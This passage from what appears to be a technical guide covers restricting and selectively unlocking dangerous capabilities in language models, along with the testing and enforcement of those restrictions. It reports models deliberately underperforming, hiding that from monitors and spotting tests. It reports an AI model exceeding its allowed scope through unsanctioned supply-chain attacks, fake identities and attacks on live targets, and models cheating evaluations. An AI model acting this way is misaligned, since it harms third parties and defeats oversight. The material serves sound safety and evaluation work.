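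Such a sudden collapse probably depends on the choice of examples. Qi and colleagues had warned that an attacker might search for harmless-looking data that does unusual damage. So a developer can't judge an adapter's safety from its size or from how harmless its training data looks.

A somewhat larger model does not solve the problem either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on harmful data made refusals collapse in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, just as it did in smaller models.

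One remedy, SaLoRA, keeps the adapter's changes away from the directions in the network that are linked to safe behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* reports that the Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after harmless training with SaLoRA. But when 5% of the training data consisted of harmful questions and answers, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model. With ordinary LoRA, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time.

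This is a serious limitation for the testing firm's adapter. Its training data would include answers to requests that the base model had learned to refuse, so it would look more like the harmful data than the harmless data.

### Removing refusals in one field

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the firm's case, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They took two models of about 7 billion weights and collected 620 cybersecurity prompts that one refused and 700 that the other refused. They trained LoRA adapters to make those refusals less likely, without showing the models any harmful answers.

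The table gives refusal rates before and after this training. The "general danger" category, which the researchers call "safety", is a mixed set of dangerous requests. MMLU, the broad knowledge test, measures whether the model became worse overall.

| Model | Cybersecurity refusals | General danger refusals | Toxicity refusals | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 67% | 94% | 100% | 59.7 |
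| Mistral, after | 6% | 64% | 99% | 59.4 |
| Qwen, before | 93% | 98% | 100% | 71.7 |
| Qwen, after | 10% | 91% | 100% | 71.5 |

Mistral's refusal rate fell by 30 percentage points in a category that the researchers weren't trying to change, while its knowledge score barely changed. A developer who checked only that the model was still useful would have missed the problem. Qwen's refusal rate fell by only seven points, so the size of the side effect depends heavily on the model.

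Unlocking a broader category weakened other refusals more. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's refusals of generally dangerous requests, its cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10% and its refusals of biased requests from 96.5% to 39.5%. This is another reason to write a narrow access profile.

To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the internal representations of the categories in an early layer of Mistral. Cybersecurity overlapped most with general danger, which overlapped with all the others. These overlaps match the pattern of side effects. If they also do so in larger models, a developer could use them to decide which other safeguards to test first.

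Mushtaq and colleagues also tried adding examples of refusals from the affected fields. Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests recovered fully, to 69.5%, but its rate for biased requests reached only 56.5%. They report this only for the broader category, so it is unclear how well the remedy would repair an adapter that unlocks cybersecurity.

A developer could also train a second adapter to restore the lost refusals. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that a LoRA adapter trained to refuse harmful requests can make a model safer with negligible loss of general performance. But adapters can interfere with each other, as He and colleagues found with Locket, so the developer would need to test the two adapters together.

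These side effects make the base model's knowledge more important. Suppose the testing firm's adapter also weakens refusals about dangerous viruses. The testers can then get advanced virology information if the base model learned it in training, but only poorly informed answers if it didn't.

A biology filter outside the model can stop some of these answers, but an adapter could weaken the filter too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers that read a model's activations generally need retraining for each new model version. An adapter also changes the activations, so a developer should recheck these classifiers for each adapter.

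### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to refusing requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then answered unrelated questions by expressing a desire to harm people and take over the world. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Each training run used a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 5,400 examples. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well-behaved they were.

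Only two of the 12 models became consistently worse, but both were large. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, scored 3.1 points lower than its secure-code copy in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other. Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. The evidence for a link with size comes mostly from a few large models, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to frontier models.

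Stopping training earlier often prevented the misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared. Across all the affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last point before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect earlier versions of GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate removed about three-quarters of the effect and kept nearly all of the skill.

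The remedy worked less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became worse, and none could keep 90% of the new skill without also becoming misaligned. This is partly unsurprising because the test included questions about harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice directly affects. But an exploit-writing adapter may also teach a skill close to the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

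A smaller adapter isn't necessarily safer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

Standard tests can also miss the effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. Some models still showed the effect after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

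One of their experiments especially relevant to approved users used training data in which users openly asked for insecure code for educational purposes, much as a penetration tester might ask for an exploit. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment with this data, but Dubiński and colleagues found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

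An exploit-writing adapter could therefore pass a general safety test and still behave badly in the testing firm's work, where nearly every prompt resembles the training data. These experiments mostly used deliberately bad examples, so they don't show that a carefully made adapter would have this problem. They still give the developer good reason to check for it with realistic security tasks as well as general questions.

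### A stolen session and a stolen adapter

This invented example shows why it matters where the developer keeps the adapter. A developer has 1,000 approved accounts, and attackers compromise 1% of them each year:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 incidents a year

If the model and adapter stay on the developer's servers, an attacker has access only until the developer blocks the account. If the developer takes an average of three days to notice and block each account, ten attackers get 10 × 3 = 30 days of access in total. If it takes 30 days, they get 300. The total is the same whether the server unlocks the capability with an adapter or by relaxing guardrails. Blocking an account prevents further requests, but it doesn't undo the harm or erase what the attacker has saved.

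Now suppose that the base weights are public and each approved user holds a copy of the adapter. A compromised account might expose that copy, and the developer can't recall it. If each of the 1,000 holders has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

With only ten holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in one year and 39% over five years. Most of the harm comes from the first leak, because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Cutting the response time from 30 days to three would make little difference if the attacker copies the adapter on the first day.

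A leaked adapter unlocks only the fields it was trained on. Someone who stole a base model that already has every restricted capability could unlock all of them with some training to remove its refusals. Adapters that supply knowledge can therefore limit the damage from one theft, but only if the developer keeps the other adapters secure.

### Choosing for a particular setting

Relaxing filters is usually the cheapest option and the quickest to correct. However, using a language model to check every message adds computing time and delay. A smaller model reduces both but may be less accurate. Filters that catch more harmful requests also tend to block more legitimate ones.

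This choice suits the hospital's own staff, because the model will already answer most of their requests once the filters allow it.

The penetration-testing firm needs help that the base model refuses, so the developer can choose between a permissive variant and an adapter that removes refusals. The adapter takes less storage, but both need tests for side effects, and fixing a bad one takes more training. Neither can be called safer in general, so the developer should compare the two on refusals in other fields and on the quality of help.

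To serve the vaccine laboratory, a developer planning a new model could leave specialised virology out of the base model and supply it through an adapter or a separable module. An adapter is simpler to add later, but a module better suits users who need several capabilities together, because GRAM's modules combined better than LoRA adapters. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, either choice added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP layers.

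This approach makes some mistakes slow to correct. If the base model turns out to have learned too much virology, the developer may have to add guardrails until it can train another model. If the developer removed too much, ordinary doctors may get weak answers without seeing a refusal or learning that they could apply for access. Updating the adapter helps only the people who are allowed to use it.

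A developer who plans to publish the base weights should exclude from them any capability that would be dangerous if misused. The developer can still offer that capability to approved users through an adapter or module kept on its own servers. If a user must run everything locally, the developer has to either refuse to supply the capability or accept that a leak may be permanent.

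## Testing that the remaining restrictions survive

Under any configuration, the developer can easily check that the testing firm can now write exploits. It is harder to show that the firm still can't get help with viruses, that other customers still can't write exploits, and that the model attacks only the systems it has permission to test. The developer can start by working out which combinations to test.

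### List every profile against every capability

Suppose that the developer restricts exploit writing, virology, toxic chemistry and nuclear physics, and can switch each one on separately. That gives 16 profiles, and a table of every profile against every capability has 16 × 4 = 64 cells. Four of the rows might be:

| Profile | Exploit writing | Virology | Toxic chemistry | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
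| General public | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Penetration-testing firm | Unlocked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Vaccine laboratory | Locked | Unlocked | Locked | Locked |
| Biodefence agency | Locked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Locked |

Each of the four capabilities is off in 8 of the 16 profiles, so 32 cells should be locked. A locked cell fails if the user gets useful help, and an unlocked cell fails if an approved user doesn't. Anything forbidden to everyone, such as deploying ransomware, needs an extra column locked in all 16 rows.

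A restriction can hold in the public profile but fail in another, so testing only the public profile can miss the failure. For example, when Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's cybersecurity refusals, the model also began to answer other dangerous requests.

With 20 capabilities there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 profiles and about 21 million cells, half of them locked. The developer can't test them all, but a few groups of profiles cover the likeliest problems:

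- Every profile that a customer actually has. The gateway can refuse to serve any other profile until someone has tested it.
- The 20 profiles with everything unlocked except one capability. These are a hard case for each lock, because the side effects of all the other unlocks may add up.
- Eight profiles that cover every pair of capabilities in all four on-and-off combinations.
- A random sample of the rest. If 300 random profiles show no leak, probably fewer than about 1% of all profiles have a leak that the test can detect.

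Eight profiles can cover every pair of capabilities. One profile has every capability off. Each capability is on in four of the other seven, and no two capabilities have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four profiles from seven, which is enough for 20 capabilities. Any two capabilities are on together in at least one profile, because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Each is also on in some profile without the other, because their sets of four differ.

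These eight profiles could still miss a leak that occurs only when three particular capabilities are on. Leaks that depend on the combination of capabilities are plausible, since one of Locket's locks leaked when seven features were locked but not when all eight were.

### Test refusal and ability separately

For each locked cell, the tester sends requests through the configuration the user would get and records whether the model refused, tried and failed, or gave useful help. The tester then repeats the requests with the filters off and, if possible, with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. If the second round produces useful help, the model still has the ability and the lock is a guardrail.

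A score that counts refusals as wrong answers can understate what a model is capable of. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

These percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, uses a different correction and leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 / 44 ≈ 86%. So the same 60 responses put Astra below or above the expert baseline, depending on how the tester treats refusals.

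Neither correction shows what the model would have answered. A helpful-only version gives more direct evidence, but it was trained differently and may not be better at the task. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI took the cautious approach and reported the higher score.

A third possible explanation for a low score is that the model is underperforming on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

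Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides abilities on its own. But it does mean a tester can't rule out sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning on correct answers is a better check, since it quickly revealed the abilities hidden in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models.

### Run elicitation tests with a stated budget

The right budget for an elicitation test depends on the adversary:

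| Adversary | What the tester tries | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Jailbreaks through the normal chat or API | Attempts, hours of expert work, any automated search |
| Approved user | Requests outside the profile, with the permitted capability switched on | The same, plus the tools and running time allowed |
| Someone with the weights | Fine-tuning on the locked subject | Tokens, passes through the data, computing power, settings tried |

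The tests of GRAM are a good example of a clear fine-tuning budget, which was 512 passages from each removed domain, or about 0.5 million tokens. Roland and colleagues measured the attacked model at the point where it best predicted unseen text from the domain, as if the attacker had stopped fine-tuning at the ideal moment.

A larger budget would probably recover more of the capability. Shilov and colleagues' masked model needed about 175 times as many tokens as this budget allows to catch up with an ordinary model in biology, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 580 times as many. These studies used different models and different measures of success, so they don't establish how many tokens it generally takes to relearn a subject.

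A developer would learn more by repeating the attack with 0.5, 5, 50 and 500 million tokens and plotting how much of the restricted capability the model recovers. Running the same attack on a model that never saw the restricted material would provide a control. If the locked model learns faster than the control, it has probably kept some of the capability.

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that data filtering for protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A test without fine-tuning would have missed this possible limitation.

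For models that carry out long tasks, the budget must also cover running time. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which models tried to take over part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both succeeded in every run they completed. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time, and a reader might have concluded that it usually couldn't do the task.

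Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI stressed these results show the models' minimum capabilities. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. But a misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

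### Rerun past failures after every change

Whenever someone finds a way past a lock, the developer should save it as a test and rerun the test after each change, such as a new base model, a retrained adapter, a different filter threshold, a new combination of adapters or a rewritten system prompt. OpenAI runs such regression tests on Astra with the jailbreaks that worked on earlier models.

A model may pass an old test only because the developer has trained it on that test. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts partly guards against this, because half of the prompts in each category came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. A developer can do the same by training on some of its recorded failures and using the others only for testing.

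Real incidents are an especially useful source of tests because the failures are known to be possible. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cybersecurity challenge attacked real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of the attacks came from Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later tested Astra in a simulation based on recent attacks of this kind, but warned that tests built from past incidents won't reveal failures that no earlier model has shown.

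Tests can give misleading results, so someone has to read the transcripts. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model inferred that each group had only one because the name of a setting included "single_true". AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by a shortcut, a tester may think that a restriction has failed when the model still lacks the ability.

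### Measure over-refusal among approved users

A model that refuses every request would pass any test of its remaining restrictions, so the developer also has to test that approved users can use the capabilities unlocked for them. The best test material is work these users actually do, such as a firm's past requests with client details removed.

The developer needs a random sample of requests from ordinary work to estimate how often users get refused, and a set of difficult cases to find faults. The difficult cases give a misleadingly high refusal rate. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks from difficult cases and warns that their error rates don't represent normal use.

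The tester should count vague answers separately from refusals, since either can leave the work undone. It also helps to send each request with and without a statement of authorisation, because the models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused more often when users explained their role. For long tasks, the tester should count how often a monitor stops the model or the model stops to ask permission, because a firm that leaves an agent running overnight loses the night's work if the agent stops after ten minutes.

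The developer should then compare these results with those for the locked cells, because a single average could hide weakened restrictions. For example, a new adapter might reduce refusals of legitimate exploit work from 20% to 2% but also double the rate of successful virology jailbreaks.

### ExploitGym Honeypot

The firm needs a model that will carry out attacks, so a refusal test can't show whether the model will stay within the hospital's systems. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to test whether a model stays within the systems it is allowed to attack. In the ordinary ExploitGym, a model shows its exploit worked by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from the target.

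For the honeypot version, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag outside the permitted target. In one set-up, this flag was in an internal store of Python packages, where a flaw let an ordinary user become an administrator and steal it. Breaking in took substantial effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. To pass, the model had to leave the store alone, even after its permitted attempts had failed.

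OpenAI first reported results for its general models, tested without cyber safeguards and at their highest reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

The results for the specialised models came in November. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 94.49%. The failure rate thus fell by a factor of about 79, from 5.51% to 0.07%. In these runs, the models didn't get the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds every time, according to Help Net Security.

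Oddly, GPT-5.6-Cyber did much better than Sol, the model it came from. The extra training may have helped, but OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment tests since testing Sol, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The perfect score with safety instructions applies only when the model receives them. If the firm runs GPT-6 Cyber through its own software, the developer has to either make sure the server always adds the instructions or rely on the 99.93% figure.

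OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's perfect record gives limited evidence about other tasks, because the test included only two planted services, in unusually difficult contests.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Astra

AISI got a much worse result from Astra in a different test, which it published on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the target depends on. For the hospital's testing firm, the equivalent would be breaking into the company that makes the X-ray software.

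AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra's internet access was simulated. It looked as if someone had left it on by accident, but other language models generated the results of each action Astra took. AISI could therefore watch what Astra would try without risk to real projects.

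GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. In some runs Astra invented identities and used them to deceive software developers. It first made harmless contributions to gain their trust, then submitted malicious code. When a reviewer correctly objected, it used fake accounts to argue against the review.

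A completed attack requires both willingness and skill, so Sol's lower rate could partly reflect failed attempts. Failed attempts don't fully explain it, because Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

Clearer instructions made this behavior much less common. According to the system card, which gives earlier counts from AISI's work, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The testing firm should therefore list the permitted addresses in its instructions as well as in its contract.

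The difference between 12.0% and 29.2% is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. AISI probably changed the test, the scoring or the version of Astra between the two counts. Each figure is evidence about one set-up and shouldn't be used as a general rate of misbehaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer can fix part of this problem outside the model by allowing only a person to approve a wider scope and treating silence or an automatic message as a no.

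Astra's perfect honeypot record did not predict this result. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so they don't explain the difference. The honeypot offered a shortcut close to the assigned target, while AISI's simulation offered an apparent route to the whole internet and a history of failed attempts. OpenAI trains its models not to cheat, and that training may have carried over to the honeypot but not to the simulation. GPT-6 Cyber's 99.93% is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in AISI's simulation.

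AISI's results don't show how often an ordinary user's Astra would do this, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. They are more relevant to approved users, whose configurations relax some of those safeguards. A developer should run such a test twice for each cyber profile, once with the model alone and once with all the safeguards that remain on in normal use.

### How many clean runs are enough

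If a lock fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can find the largest p that would still give this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

| Trials with no failures | The failure rate could still be as high as |
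|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 12 trials, the 3/n approximation gives 25%, so the table uses the exact formula instead. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, so by the same calculation its true success rate could be as low as 78%. Results on the benchmarks of about 20 tasks that OpenAI used for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are similarly uncertain.

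Testing many cells requires more trials per cell. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 32 locked cells, at least one bound could easily be too low. To keep the chance of any error at 5%, the tester can replace the 3 with ln(32 / 0.05) ≈ 6.5. Claiming a failure rate below 1% in every locked cell then takes about 650 clean trials per cell, or 20,800 in total.

Even a very low failure rate matters if people use the model enough. At GPT-6 Cyber's honeypot rate of 0.07%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs is

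1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of 5.51%, only about 12 runs give the same chance. These figures apply to runs as tempting as the honeypot's, and most of the firm's work will be less tempting.

Testers should also report the number of runs behind a percentage. One failure in about 1,430 runs and ten failures in 14,300 both give a failure rate of 0.07%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.33% for the first and about 0.12% for the second.

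Repeating the same problem gives less information than trying new ones. Suppose that a tester runs 20 problems 50 times each and sees no failures in 1,000 runs. If ρ measures how alike the runs of one problem are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, a rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent runs is

1,000 / [1 + (50 − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 93, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, ten times the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

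### Attackers who adapt

The same calculations can be badly wrong about attackers, because their attempts aren't independent. They learn from each refusal and can keep reusing any prompt that works.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past a lock. A tester who sends 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of finding one. An attacker with an automated search may find one within a day and can then reuse it to unlock the model nearly every time, even though the average failure rate is still 0.01%.

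OpenAI partly allows for this by testing Astra against attacking models that adjust their approach over several turns. It reports the results by the number of attempts allowed, and Astra passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt. This is a better measure than an average, though the result still depends on how good the attacking models are.

Another approach is to report how much effort it takes to bypass a model's restrictions. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's experts found a way past every system they tested up to December 2025, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A developer can compare a figure like this with the effort a real attacker might make, but it can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, AISI published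 an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

For fine-tuning attacks, the developer can plot recovered capability against the number of fine-tuning tokens for the same purpose. In each case, the developer should let testers see earlier results and build on them, since an attacker would do the same.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo also found very little misbehaviour, but concluded that this wasn't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

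A model that suspects it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. It may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or attack freely because it thinks the targets are fake. AISI considers the second possibility the main limitation of its supply-chain test, since Astra often questioned whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The results would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when the targets really were fake, but in earlier security incidents, other models went out of scope after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated.

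In the honeypot, Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether OpenAI had made the task impossible on purpose. OpenAI used another model to look for runs in which such reasoning seemed to cause the good behaviour, but this works only if the tested model writes that reasoning down. Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol does, so the lack of any written mention of a test isn't good evidence that Astra didn't reason about one.

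The most promising remedy is to test on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's coding sessions, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

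A developer could replay the testing firm's past jobs in the same way, if the firm agreed. The replay would include the ordinary, untidy details that artificial tests lack, but rarely a chance to do something disastrous, so the developer would still need planted temptations like the honeypot.

### What an outside evaluator needs

OpenAI designed, ran and reported the honeypot test itself. That doesn't make the result wrong, and OpenAI also published Sol's 55.4% and AISI's unfavourable findings about Astra. But a developer with a product to sell chooses which problems to include and what counts as an attack, and those choices could favour the product. Developers can also make honest mistakes, as when OpenAI misconfigured Astra's health tests and corrected the scores nearly three weeks after publishing the system card.

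An outside evaluator can check such claims only with enough access:

- Each configuration exactly as users get it, and the same configuration with its filters off. The difference shows what the filters contribute.
- A helpful-only version, to measure ability without refusals. OpenAI gave SecureBio one for biology, along with two versions that had safeguards.
- A way to fine-tune the model, on the developer's computers if the weights can't leave them. Without this, the evaluator can't test what a thief could recover.
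- The model's full reasoning and a record of its actions. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from some long tasks, and Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning at all.
- The system prompts, the scope rules and the developer's list of past failures.
- The right to publish the number of runs and failures as well as percentages.

Testers need time as much as access. Apollo had access to Astra for three days, and AISI couldn't finish testing how well monitors could oversee the model during long tasks. Three days would only be enough to spot-check a model with 32 locked cells.

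Evaluators also need access to the complete system, because flaws that seem harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the evaluators first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. This attack succeeded about half the time.

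A cyber model without safeguards can do damage during the test, as AISI's July incident showed. The evaluator therefore needs a sealed network, live monitoring and a way to stop every run at once, and these should all be working before it receives the model.

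## Enforcing, monitoring and withdrawing access

A configuration that passes every test can still cause harm if the server gives the wrong person access to it. For each request, the server has to identify the user, check what they are allowed to use and choose which model should answer. OpenAI documents these steps for GPT-6 Cyber in enough detail to trace one request through them.

### Following a request to GPT-6 Cyber

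OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak only for their own internal work, so they can't build it into customer-facing products, resell it or pass on requests from outsiders. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also excludes "externally offered security services", which is what the hospital's testing firm sells. OpenAI makes an exception for approved partners, who can use its cyber models in managed services and client work through a separate programme.

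The server can't check whether the firm is following the ban, because a request identifies the account that sent it but not the person who asked the question. If the firm put a chatbot on its website and forwarded visitors' questions to GPT-6 Cyber, those requests could pass every check below.

Suppose that the firm has joined the partner programme and has the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A tester's program asks the model, through the API, to test the hospital's X-ray server. The request has to meet these conditions:

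1. **Organisation:** OpenAI has verified the business and approved it for this model. Staff log in through the company's single sign-on, which OpenAI requires wherever an organisation uses Daybreak Red.
2. **Project:** The request belongs to a project, a division of the firm's API account with its own keys and settings. An owner of the whole organisation has turned on Daybreak Red for it. The project's own owner can't do this, and the account's default project is never eligible.
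3. **Key:** The program sends an API key, a secret string that OpenAI issued for that project.
4. **Network address:** The request comes from an internet address on the firm's allowlist.
5. **Request setting:** The program asks for Daybreak Red access.
6. **Model:** The program gives the exact name of GPT-6 Cyber. In a system built on adapters, the gateway would attach the permitted adapter at this point.
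7. **Monitoring:** If the project has an agreement that OpenAI will not keep its data, it generally also needs a special monitoring system, described below.

OpenAI's monitors then check the work itself. They also limit requests that could severely damage essential services, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Vanguard USA reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

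A tester who uses Codex with a ChatGPT login gets Daybreak through a role in the firm's workspace (its shared ChatGPT account). OpenAI advises workspace owners to leave Daybreak off in the default settings so new employees don't get it automatically.

### How the checks fail

The first check can fail because of a technical fault on the developer's side. OpenAI found such a fault in its identity verification and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It told users who received an email about the fault to apply again.

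A default can also unlock too much. According to OpenAI, a request that omits the access setting gets the highest Daybreak tier available to it on earlier models, but standard safeguards from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards. The new default is safer, but a firm that uses both old and new models could run the same program on each, without the setting, and get different safeguards.

A similar gap can arise because the firm configures ChatGPT logins and API projects separately. Removing an employee's Codex role doesn't turn off the API project. An employee can also sign in to Codex with an API key, and access then depends on the project that issued the key. A tester who has lost the role but kept a copy of the key might still get in.

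Sharing a key causes problems even if nobody steals it. If twelve testers use the same key, the server can identify the project but not the person, and the firm can't cut off one tester without replacing the key for everyone. The firm could instead give each tester a separate key, or send all requests through its own gateway and record who made them.

Protecting a login doesn't protect an API key. Individual Daybreak Blue users need a physical security key whose secret can't be copied, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. But an API key is ordinary text that works for anyone who has it, unless another check blocks them. The allowlist would block someone using a stolen API key from outside the firm's network, but not someone who controls a computer inside it.

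Finally, the model that answers may not be the one the tester chose. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described sending high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's current troubleshooting guide still mentions fallback models. As with a missing adapter, the tester could mistake a weaker model's failure for evidence that a flaw is harmless.

An alias, a general name that stands for a particular model, can hide the same problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the model behind that name, so a program that requests "Daybreak Red" doesn't get GPT-6 Cyber.

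### Testing the request path

OpenAI suggests checking access with the earlier request for a React Server Components exploit, run only on a local copy. The firm can send this request along every route that should work and every route that shouldn't:

| Possible fault | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong default | Leave the access setting out, once for each model in use | Standard safeguards |
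| Access still on | Turn Daybreak off and send the same request to a general model | Standard safeguards |
| Different tools | Send the request through Codex and each API interface | Only the access that the firm approved for that tool |
| Wrong project | Ask for GPT-6 Cyber with a key from an unapproved project | An error |
| Shared key | Pick a request from yesterday's log and ask who sent it | One named person or program |
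| Stolen key | Use a valid key from an address that is not on the allowlist | An error |
| Fallback model | Compare the requested model with the one in the log, then send the request directly to the fallback | The log names the model that answered, and the fallback keeps its own restrictions |
| Customer-facing use | Send the request through the firm's public website | It never reaches the Daybreak project |

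The tester should wait before trusting a result, because a change can take about 10 minutes to reach a workspace and 15 minutes to reach an API project. OpenAI warns that an approved model may work without appearing in the list of available models, so its absence from the list doesn't prove that access is off.

A refusal doesn't prove that access is off, since an approved model can still refuse. Suppose the approved configuration answers this request 90% of the time. If access were still on, a single attempt would have a 10% chance of ending in refusal and missing the fault. Five independent attempts would all end in refusal with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

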